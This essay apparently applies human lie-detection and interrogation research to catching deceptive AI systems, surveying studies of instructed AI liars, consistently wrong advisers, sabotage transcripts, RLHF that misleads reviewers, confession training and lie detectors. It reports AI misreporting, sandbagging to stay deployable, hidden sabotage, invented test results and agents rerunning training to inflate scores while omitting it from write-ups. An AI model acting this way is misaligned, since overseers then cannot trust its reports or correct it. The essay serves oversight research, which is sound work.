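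Much of the concern is about accusatory interrogation, in which the interrogator treats the suspect as guilty, confronts him with the accusation, resists his denials and may offer excuses that make the crime seem less serious. In information-gathering interviews, which countries including the United Kingdom and Norway have adopted, the interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and then explores any contradictions. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods*, found that accusatory methods produced more true confessions than direct questioning, but also more false ones. Their results favoured information-gathering interviews, which seem to protect innocent suspects without losing confessions from guilty ones. However, they had few studies to draw on and recommend caution.

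More true confessions may not be worth having if they come with more false ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police question 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. With direct questions, 40 guilty and 2 innocent people confess, so about 5% of the confessions are false. With accusatory methods, 60 guilty and 10 innocent people confess, so about 14% are false. The police have solved more cases, but each confession is weaker evidence of guilt. They also can't rely on spotting the false ones, since the investigators who judged the prison inmates' confessions did no better than chance.

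Strategic Use of Evidence fits well with information-gathering, because the interviewer needs the suspect to talk freely before revealing any evidence. The expert in the cheating study, who was qualified in the Reid technique, was closer to the accusatory style when he suggested that cheating for money was not so bad. His success with four cheating students is not a good reason to use the same tactic on frightened suspects in a long interrogation.

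### What the methods need from the speaker

Each of these methods relies on something a human liar usually has to do or feel, so whether it can expose an AI system's lies depends partly on whether the system also has to do or feel that when it lies.

| Condition | Methods that rely on it | How a person can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The liar must invent events | Unexpected questions, reverse order, separate questioning of partners | Describe something that really happened on another day |
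| The liar must remember what she said | Repeated interviews | Rehearse, or keep notes |
| The liar must guess what the questioner knows | Strategic Use of Evidence, requests for checkable details | Learn what the evidence is beforehand |
| The liar must fear being caught | Strategic Use of Evidence, encouragement to confess | Have nothing to lose |

The questioner also needs the suspect to talk, since a suspect who stays silent can't contradict anything. Strategic Use of Evidence also requires reliable evidence about the event, so it suits theft investigations but not airport passenger screening.

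Fear of being caught helps the questioner because it makes a guilty person hide things. If Clara didn't fear suspicion, she could admit she was in the office and deny only the theft, and the fingerprint would be of little use. But innocent people can fear suspicion too. An innocent guide who knows she wasn't supposed to be in the office may deny going there, and so contradict the fingerprint just as a thief would.

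## How often do people catch AI systems that mislead them?

When people know that one of two AI systems may be lying and can question both, they find the liar only slightly more often than they would by guessing. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detective game that was open for three days to visitors at an Italian-language science festival. Each player read a short case file about a crime, such as an insulting email sent from the festival's account, and then questioned two AI suspects.

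Both suspects ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Both were told in their instructions that the one judged guilty would be permanently shut down. The guilty suspect was allowed to lie, but the innocent one had to tell the truth. Each player could type up to four questions to each suspect, then chose which one to shut down. Neither suspect saw the other's conversation.

Players finished 415 games and chose correctly in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Their true accuracy probably lies between about 52% and 61%, so they had some ability to find the liar, but not much.

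An average judge of human lies, usually right 54% of the time, would be right about 57% of the time when choosing between a liar and an honest suspect. The festival players were right almost exactly as often, even though they could ask questions and most judges in the older experiments could not.

Asking more questions didn't help. In the 163 games in which players used all eight questions, they were right 56.4% of the time. Candussio and colleagues also looked at what players asked:

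| What the player did | Share of games | Correct in these games | Correct in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused a suspect directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact of the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asked a hypothetical, such as what the other suspect would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

In about two-thirds of the games, players asked both suspects many of the same questions, but this was not reliably linked to success. Players who made accusations did nearly ten points worse, though by a simple test the difference just misses the usual level of statistical significance. They may have already made up their minds, or an accusation may have given the guilty suspect a chance to deny it convincingly.

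Asking about facts probably failed because the players had no evidence of their own. An interviewer using Strategic Use of Evidence holds back evidence from the suspect, but the players couldn't do this because the suspects knew everything in the case file. In one scenario the innocent suspect also had something to hide. It had been switched off at the time of the crime, found this embarrassing and would mention it only if the player asked about that period.

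Accuracy was 59.9% for the email case, 55.4% for a theft of bank passwords and 46.7% for an AI villain posing as a superhero. Impersonation may be harder to detect, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### The clues that players missed

The guilty suspects' answers did differ from the innocent suspects'. They contained three times as many questions back to the detective (0.36 per answer, compared with 0.12), more often included a hedge such as "perhaps" (29.8% of answers, compared with 16.6%), and were slightly shorter (71 words, compared with 75). Candussio and colleagues built a statistical classifier from these three clues and the use of trailing dots, and it identified the guilty suspect in 75.6% of games. Choosing the suspect that wrote less would have been right 60.8% of the time.

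This comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on hundreds of games in which the researchers knew who was guilty, then tested on other games with the same scenarios and instructions. The players had no such practice. The best clue, answering a question with a question, may also have come from the instructions. In all three scenarios, they told the guilty suspect to divert the conversation if the detective asked about the crime, and replying with a question is an easy way to do that. A model that had learned to lie during training might not leave this clue.

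Under the same assumptions as for d′, the classifier's score converts to an accuracy of about 69% on single suspects. Hartwig and Bond estimated 68% for equations that combine cues to human lying. So the players detected an AI liar about as well as people detect human liars, and the classifier did about as well as the equations. That could be a coincidence, since the game used one model, three stories and an unusually explicit permission to lie.

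GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, and the players were whoever happened to visit the stand. The researchers treated every answer as independent when they tested individual clues, but answers from the same game resemble one another, so the results for the clues look more certain than they are. This matters less for the classifier, which made one prediction per game.

### Advisers that are always wrong

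Unlike the festival players, who knew that somebody was lying to them, people who ask an AI system for advice usually have no such warning. They can keep following its advice even when it is wrong every time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this.

In the first three, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in most cases by chatting with GPT-4.5. Some students had an adviser that argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions, and others had one that argued for the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student. The table shows how many students who chatted with the adviser then switched to its answer:

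| Student's view of the fifth question | Told the right answer after each question? | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never learned the right answers trusted the two advisers about equally (38% and 48%, a difference within the range of chance). In the bottom row, nearly half of the students with a consistently wrong adviser followed its advice and gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in.

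Students who learned the right answers became much warier of the bad adviser. Feedback helps people far less when they judge human lies, but these students only had to learn that one adviser was unreliable. Even so, 61% of the unsure students followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row.

People resisted false advice slightly more than true advice. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI adviser disagreed with the person and its past record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. People accepted 81% of its true answers and 71% of its false ones. If accepting an answer counts as judging it true in a lie detection experiment, these rates give a d′ of about 0.32. But the difference came mainly from people who were already confident in their own answers, and so needed advice least. The estimated gap in acceptance between true and false advice was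 about one percentage point for someone 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for someone 90% confident.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was another participant in some conversations and GPT-5 in the rest. GPT-5 won agreement 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. On the final question, the human advisers persuaded 65% of people when defending a right answer and 33% when defending a wrong one, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. GPT-5's smaller gap suggests that people find it harder to tell a model's false arguments from its true ones than to do the same with a human's, but the two gaps did not differ reliably. Even when defending a right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

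The older model, GPT-4.5, sometimes revealed that it was defending a false answer by conceding. On the questions used in the fourth experiment, it had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to catch a newer model by waiting for it to back down under pressure.

### Reading the conversation afterwards

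A reviewer often sees a conversation or a record of work only after it is over. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), paid online raters read transcripts of AI assistants and answered whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The transcripts came from three earlier tests:

| Test | What the deceptive assistant did | Deceptive transcripts | Correct verdicts by individual raters |
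|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | Defended wrong answers to factual questions | 67 of 100 | 73.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Posed as a tutor to get the user to click a link, run code or find an email address | 64 of 100 | 77.8% |
| SHADE-Arena | Carried out a harmful task while doing its assigned work | 71 of 106 | 43.8% |

The first two scores are much higher than 54%, but about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive. If the portion that Xu and colleagues used for scoring had the same mixture, someone who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67% on Web of Lies and 64% on Hidden Agenda. A rater who recognised 90% of the deceptive transcripts and only 40% of the honest ones would have scored about 73% on Web of Lies. Without separate figures for deceptive and honest transcripts, we don't know how well the raters could distinguish them.

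The raters also had advantages that judges in lie detection experiments lack. They could look up online the facts that a Web of Lies assistant was disputing. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor's request that a student run obscure code is odd even if the tutor says nothing false. The raters may have recognised a dangerous request rather than a lie, as the Dutch survey respondents recognised familiar frauds.

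Both tests counted a transcript as deceptive only if the assistant had succeeded, meaning that its original user had followed the hidden request or lost confidence in a correct answer. Raters caught many of these deceptions, presumably in part because the wording of the question led them to look for something suspicious.

SHADE-Arena's low score is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript honest if the assistant had done its assigned work but not completed the harmful task. Some of these assistants may have tried the harmful task and failed, in which case a rater who correctly called the attempt suspicious would have been marked wrong. The score may also be low because the sabotage was hard to see, since it consisted of a few steps hidden among many routine ones.

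### Does training on approval make mistakes harder to catch?

In these studies, the researchers told the AI to deceive. A well-known experiment seemed to show that ordinary training on human approval could also teach AI to mislead people without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval for their answers to questions about long passages and for programs they wrote. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method of training on people's ratings described earlier.

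The researchers then had people check the models' work from before and after this training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how many wrong answers they approved, counting only the tasks on which the model was wrong both before and after training:

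| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Arguments that people tend to find convincing in this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Answers that chatbot users tend to prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call these approvals "false positives", but someone looking for errors would count them as misses.

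After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved more of their work. Reviewers still made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds instead of 540). On the questions, the trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for the wrong choice. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of a reviewer's tests. In one of the three set-ups, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing.

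In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the experiment and found serious faults in the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before they reached the model. According to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The second model, which assigned the rewards, wasn't given the passage. The model in training therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the second model couldn't check its answers against the passage, so training could only improve how convincing the arguments sounded.

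Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used chatbot users' preferences, but they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference.

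Chandna and colleagues' criticism has limits too. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't ask people to judge the retrained model's answers. For the programming task, they found that the training code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and allowed only short programs. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't repeat the training to find out. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers often work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues replied that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned this.

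Nobody in this dispute denies that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Chandna and colleagues think this is clear in theory and has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how often or how strongly standard training on paid raters' judgements has this effect.

The reviewers' mistakes were real, however the answers were produced. With the passage in front of them, they approved up to 70% of the wrong answers from a model that had learned only to sound right. The experiment is a useful warning about training a model with a judge who can't check its work, but its figures shouldn't be used to predict the results of a properly run training process.

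### Catching a lie and catching an error

Most of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' question task were probably not lies. A model that has seen only a tenth of a passage usually can't know the right answer, so it is guessing. It may have lied about the evidence it invented, but nobody tested what it represented as true. The reviewers were trying to catch errors and the festival players were trying to catch a liar, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

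People find it hard to tell deliberate deception from accidental error, even when they know that something is wrong. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told an adviser to argue for certain false answers. At the end, they asked students to rate how likely each of two explanations was: that the adviser's false statements were accidental errors, and that it had instructions to mislead them. Students whose adviser had been wrong four times had noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated the two explanations about equally likely, with averages of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

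A reviewer who has to accept or reject a piece of work mainly needs to catch errors. A faulty program fails in the same way whether or not the model knew about the fault, so a reviewer can find the fault by running the program. Reviewers who check for errors can still miss misleading omissions and emphasis.

Someone deciding whether to keep using the model also needs to know whether it lied. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of a model's 1,000 reports and finds two that are false. If these are honest mistakes and the 50 are typical, about 40 of the 1,000 reports are false. But if the model lies mainly in reports it predicts nobody will check, the total could be much higher. Choosing the reports at random, so that the model can't predict which ones the reviewer will check, would make the estimate reliable, but it wouldn't show whether the false reports were lies or mistakes.

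### How well do the human figures predict these results?

When people have only an AI's words to go on, they tell deception from honesty about as well as research on human lies predicts. The festival players' accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, the same as the average for judges of people, and the pooled figure from the advice experiments is 0.32. The two tasks were quite different, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one game. But the newest model that people questioned or took advice from in these studies, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and d′ could be lower for a more persuasive model.

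The human figures are much less useful for predicting how many false statements people will accept. Judges in lie detection experiments believe about 52% of lies. In the conversations with AI advisers, acceptance of false answers ranged from 21% among confident students who had learned to distrust the adviser to 96% among unsure students whose adviser had been right four times. Levine's theory fits these results better than his critics' theory in one respect, because students trusted the AI from the first question and mostly stopped only when someone showed them that it was wrong. To find out how many false reports its reviewers will accept, an organisation has to plant some and count how many they accept.

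Accuracy can also fall below the 54% average. In Wen and colleagues' three set-ups, reviewers judged correctly about 42%, 52% and 54% of the time after the model was trained. A model trained on approval practises thousands of times on the same kind of judge and learns from each verdict, which human liars rarely get to do. The experiment was faulty, but it shows that people can do worse than chance when a model's answers have been selected for looking right to a judge who couldn't check them.

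## Does questioning an AI system expose its lies?

Good questions expose human liars because inventing a story is hard, the liar has to remember it, she doesn't know what the questioner knows, and she fears being caught. Some of these conditions hold only partly for a language model, and others hardly at all. But a reviewer can test a model in ways a detective can't test a suspect, such as asking it the same question a hundred times without it remembering the earlier attempts.

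### Do the four conditions hold for a language model?

A model can easily invent a story. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, told several models to lie and found that the lies were almost always plausible. When lying about who developed Windows 95, for instance, a model would name another company rather than give an absurd answer. A model can therefore probably handle unexpected questions or a request to tell the story backwards. Lying does take some effort, since the models lied more reliably when they could first think the lie through in writing. An invented test result will also have no matching entry in a log that the model can't edit.

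Within one conversation, a model has little need to remember its lie, because it produces each new word from the text of the conversation so far. It also tends to stick to its story. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time under follow-up questions, without being told to. Between conversations, a model usually remembers nothing unless its developer has given it a way to save notes. A reviewer can therefore question two copies separately, as police do with suspected accomplices. However, the copies share the same numerical settings, so they may invent the same lie without having agreed on it.

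The third condition holds best. A model can't know what evidence a reviewer has unless she mentions it or the model can work it out, and there are signs that models take into account what people can check. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) cites an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that invented a report of search results, knowing that the user couldn't check it. An unexpected check may catch a model that lies in such cases. But an agent that has worked in a company's files may know which logs exist, and so guess what the reviewer can see.

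Nobody knows whether a model can feel fear, but Strategic Use of Evidence only requires the guilty speaker to hide information, and training can produce that without fear. *AuditBench* (2026) gave copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and then trained them not to confess. The models admitted their behaviour less often afterwards, even in response to prompts they hadn't seen in training.

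### Starting the interview again

A reviewer questioning an AI system can save the conversation, ask a question, then return to the saved point and ask a different one. She can reveal her evidence to one copy of the system and withhold it from another, or change the wording, tone or language. A detective can't repeat a first interview this way, because a human suspect remembers any evidence the detective has mentioned.

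Whether a model admits to deception can depend heavily on the language of the question. Cooney and colleagues designed one of their models to do badly on purpose on maths questions asked in English, and to deny this when asked in English but admit it when asked in Spanish. Repeating the question in English might reveal nothing, even after many attempts, but trying a few other languages could quickly produce a confession. Real models may have similar quirks that nobody knows to look for.

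Repeating a question is sometimes enough to get a true answer. Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models whose training leads them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models mostly refused or gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, which shows that they had the knowledge. The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times and compared the answers with facts from an uncensored model. With ten answers per question, the smaller of their two main models gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, the same model gave 73%.

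Asking the same question repeatedly works less well when the reviewer doesn't already know the facts. If a model gives nine false answers and one true one, the reviewer can't tell which is true, and a majority vote would choose the lie. Honest models also vary their answers when they are unsure, so disagreement between answers is a good reason to check them but doesn't show that the model is lying.

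Casademunt and colleagues also ran a test that would be impossible with a person, showing each model its own answer as if another model had written it and asking whether it was accurate. The models judged these answers almost as well as the uncensored model did. Asking them directly whether their last response contained anything inaccurate or biased worked less well. The larger model falsely confessed to more of its truthful answers, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

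This method suits questions about public facts, because the second copy of the model can judge the answer from its own knowledge. But if an agent reports that it ran tests, a second copy that sees only the report cannot check whether the agent ran them.

Another approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each of their answers on how likely it was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. In scenarios that gave the models a reason to deceive without telling them to, Qwen3-32B tended to rate its deceptive answers low for truth but not as low for firmness. If you took one deceptive and one honest answer at random, the truth rating would pick out the deceptive one about 88% of the time on one benchmark and 86% on another, compared with 73% and 72% for the firmness rating.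 For a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the truth rating would do so 72% and 83% of the time. People judging human lies manage about 57%.

Asking a model "How likely is this to be true?" therefore seems better than asking "Do you stand by this?" The truth ratings stayed lower for deceptive answers even when the researchers asked in a new conversation that contained only the original question and the answer. But the deception labels came from another model that read the written reasoning, and one of the benchmarks was MASK, so some answers labeled deceptive may have been fiction. The method also failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared in the prompt. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true. They may have believed those answers, and so not have been lying, or the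 training may have changed their ratings too.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the lie

A model's answers to irrelevant questions can also show that it has lied. Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector on this idea:

1. The model makes a statement that may be a lie.
2. The investigator asks one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Some concern lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some concern facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some have no right answer ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?").
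3. The investigator records the answer, resets the conversation to the point just after the statement and asks the next question. The model never sees more than one of them at a time.
4. A simple statistical formula turns the 48 answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. The researchers fitted it to lies and honest answers that GPT-3.5 had given on instruction.

The detector doesn't need to know whether the original statement was true, and it doesn't rely on a confession: GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying when asked "Did you just lie?" *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*, by one of the method's authors, explains why denials can still be useful. On one set of questions, lying models called their previous statement accurate 73% of the time, and honest models did so 95% of the time. A "yes" is weaker evidence of honesty than the post claims. If half the statements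 were lies, a "yes" would lower the chance of a lie only from 50% to 43%, while a "no" would raise it to 84%. Most of the information therefore comes from the "no" answers, and combining many questions makes up for their rarity.

The detector was nearly perfect on new questions of the same kind, and it also worked on several models it hadn't been fitted to. It was then tested on 52 role-playing scenarios, such as selling a breed of dog prone to illness, that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to. There it scored a lie above an honest answer 76% of the time. When models gave wrong answers to agree with a user, the figure was 42%, which is worse than chance.

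Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the detector's score closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its next answers (correlations of .84 to .96). So it seems to detect a readiness to keep lying rather than a trace of the particular lie. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the score stayed low. The detector can therefore tell some lies from errors, which reviewers find hard, but it may miss a model that lies once, about one thing, and is otherwise honest. In newer tests by Cooney and colleagues, a version of the method had 85% balanced accuracy on models told to lie but only 50%, the same as guessing, on models trained to lie.

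### Rewarding a model for confessing

Police interviewers encourage confessions by making the consequences seem less serious, while OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for honest ones. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a second text, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult decisions. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

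In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model will usually get more reward for confessing honestly, even if it can sometimes fool the confession judge. They imagine a hard programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. A false denial might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, but a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing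 is the better strategy.

This argument is weakest for misbehaviour that is hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose a judge would spot some subtle tampering only 1% of the time, but would misread an honest account of it as inaccurate 10% of the time. A model would then get more reward by confessing to something trivial and leaving out the tampering. Critics have raised this problem, and Boaz Barak has replied that OpenAI is exploring both heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering and judges with more computing power than the model.

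OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including cheating, inventing facts and scheming. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is larger. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

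### Did the model have anything to hide?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks these results provide little evidence about lying. OpenAI found no deliberate omissions when it analyzed the errors, or when it then examined the model from before confession training. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards. Marks suspects that the training made confessions more thorough rather than more honest, and wants to see the training tested on a model that would otherwise give dishonest confessions.

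Barak and Gabriel Wu, two of the authors, accepted much of this. Barak agreed that they hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, and that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well even without the training. Wu thought Marks's explanation might be right but didn't rule out a gain in honesty. He pointed to the experiment that produced the false word counts, in which the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model fooled the judge more often with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Nobody had told this model to deceive; it learned to because its training rewarded deception.

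Marks was not persuaded, because the researchers hadn't repeated the training without rewarding confessions. He expected a model trained without that reward to keep admitting the trick, perhaps more readily. Barak expected its confessions to stay about as accurate as they had been at the start. That comparison would show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward, but it wouldn't involve a model that was actively hiding something.

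Marks's own group has trained models that did have something to hide. Teaching models to report their deception raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% across five tests that differed from the training, three of which used models trained to lie. Nearly half of the answers were still dishonest. The group also tried to create a special channel for honest reports, but it worked no better than training the model to be more honest in general.

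Barak and colleagues later reported a case that comes closer to concealment. In one test, the model had been told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it sometimes admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. They regard most of these responses as borderline cases. But an overseer would most want to know the missing reason, because a model that underperforms to get itself deployed is much more worrying than one that gets questions wrong.

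Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to whatever people ask about but leave out what nobody thought to ask. Training a model to confess may also change how it does its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small set of extra numerical settings that are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### When a model confesses to something it didn't do

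Models can give in to very little pressure. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) cites earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?" often led a model to change its answer, and likens this to people, especially young children, who alter their memories to fit what others suggest. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often didn't object to a false statement in a user's question, even if they could identify it as false when asked to check it. They objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. So if a reviewer states as fact that an agent skipped a test, the agent may apologize whether or not it skipped the test.

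Some models confess to faults they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models, with no hidden behaviour, about four kinds of misconduct, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 31 of 160 answers, while two newer Qwen models confessed in one and four. Llama also answered that it had a hidden objective. A version of Llama that did have a hidden objective contradicted itself. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective, "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective, and "yes" when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world, though it had no such objective.

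Detail doesn't make such confessions more credible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that was trained on another model's outputs and had no implanted quirk. It still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, mostly about keeping users engaged and collecting data. The wording of the question largely determined the details. Police may treat details that only the culprit could know as support for a confession, but a reviewer questioning a model first has to make sure that she didn't supply the details herself.

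Explanations of past behaviour have a similar weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which models' explanations of their answers demonstrably differed from how they had reached them. Such a model may have no better access to its reasons than someone reading the transcript. Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of how they would behave in a described situation had almost no correlation with how they did behave (.04 on average). Their answers to questions about AI assistants in general predicted their behaviour slightly better (.16). The models also tended to understate their harmful behaviour, and on two of the tests they denied it almost every time.

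So the same question can produce false confessions from one model and false denials from another. How reliable a confession is depends on the model and on the base rate of misconduct. Imagine 1,000 reports, of which 50 conceal misconduct, and a model that confesses to 90% of its real misconduct. If it also confesses falsely on 20% of the honest reports, roughly Llama's rate, the reviewer gets 45 true confessions and 190 false ones, so only 19% are true. If it confesses falsely on 2.5% of them, like the worse of the two Qwen models, the false confessions drop to about 24, and about 65% of all confessions are true.

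A reviewer can estimate the rate of false confessions by asking about things she knows the model didn't do. Cooney and colleagues included control questions for this reason, asking models that were hiding an assumption about the user's sex whether they also knew the user's age or hair colour.

### An agent that says it ran all the tests

OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it had not done. The following example is invented, but it concerns a claim of that kind. An agent changes a company's payment software and reports that it ran all 200 tests and that they passed. The reviewer has a log, which the agent can't open, showing that it ran only 180 and skipped the 20 that dealt with refunds. She saves the conversation and puts a different question to each of three copies:

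| Question | If the agent is hiding the skipped tests | If it had run them all |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation: "You didn't really run all the tests, did you?" | It may deny this or apologise | It may deny this or apologise |
| Open request: "Describe how you tested the change, step by step." | It may describe a full run, or be vague about refunds | It should give an account that fits the log |
| Specific question: "Which refund test took longest, and how long did it take?" | It has to invent an answer, avoid the question or admit the gap | It should give the answer in the log, if it still has the output |

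The accusation is the least useful question, since both kinds of agent could give the same answers. It also tells the agent what the reviewer suspects. This no longer affects the other copies, but in a single conversation it would spoil later questions. Accusing the AI suspects did not improve the festival players' results.

The open request gives the agent a chance to correct its report, and commits it to an account if it doesn't. But a fluent account doesn't prove that the report is true. The specific question is the most useful because the reviewer already knows the answer and the agent doesn't know that she does. If the agent says a certain refund test took 14 seconds, she knows this is false without judging how it sounds.

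She still doesn't know whether the agent lied. It may have misread its output, believed that everything ran, and filled in a plausible time when asked for one. She could return to the saved point and ask how likely it is that all 200 tests ran. A low estimate would suggest that the agent had doubts it left out of its report. She could also accuse a fresh copy of skipping a test that the log shows it ran. If it apologises for that too, she can't treat its apologies as evidence. A single answer could be a fluke, so she should put each question to several copies.

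The log alone is enough to reject the work. The questions help her decide how much to trust reports she has no log for, so they should be about records the agent has no reason to think she has.

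## Does checking an AI against records, other models or an opponent work?

The reviewer in the refund example could catch a false report because she had a log to check it against, much as a police interviewer checks a suspect's account against fingerprints. Reviewers of AI outputs often have more evidence than a detective does, because software can record every command an agent runs and every file it changes. Where no record exists, they can have other models assess the output, or have one model argue against another.

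### Comparing a report with the record of the work

The research group Epoch AI had unusually full records when it tested whether AI agents could do research on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI then compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded.

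The transcripts showed that when the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above a method's true level, even if the method does nothing. Both models had recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Fable 5's method had not improved performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% when the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training and counted only the part within the rules.

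A reviewer who checked each sentence against the record might still have passed both write-ups. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to start from the log and ask what a reader would have wanted to know, which takes much longer than looking up the report's claims. The reviewer may also need to know the subject. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the human method, built on it without mentioning it. One clue was that Astra had searched its starting code for the method's abbreviation, which a reviewer who had never heard of the method wouldn't recognise.

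Even a complete and accurate record can leave the important question open:

| Statement in a report | Record to compare it with | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "All 200 tests passed." | Log of the test run | The tests may not cover the fault |
| "The new method scored higher." | Scores from every run, including discarded ones | The gain may be luck |
| "The contract lets us cancel." | The contract | Another clause may override the one in the report |

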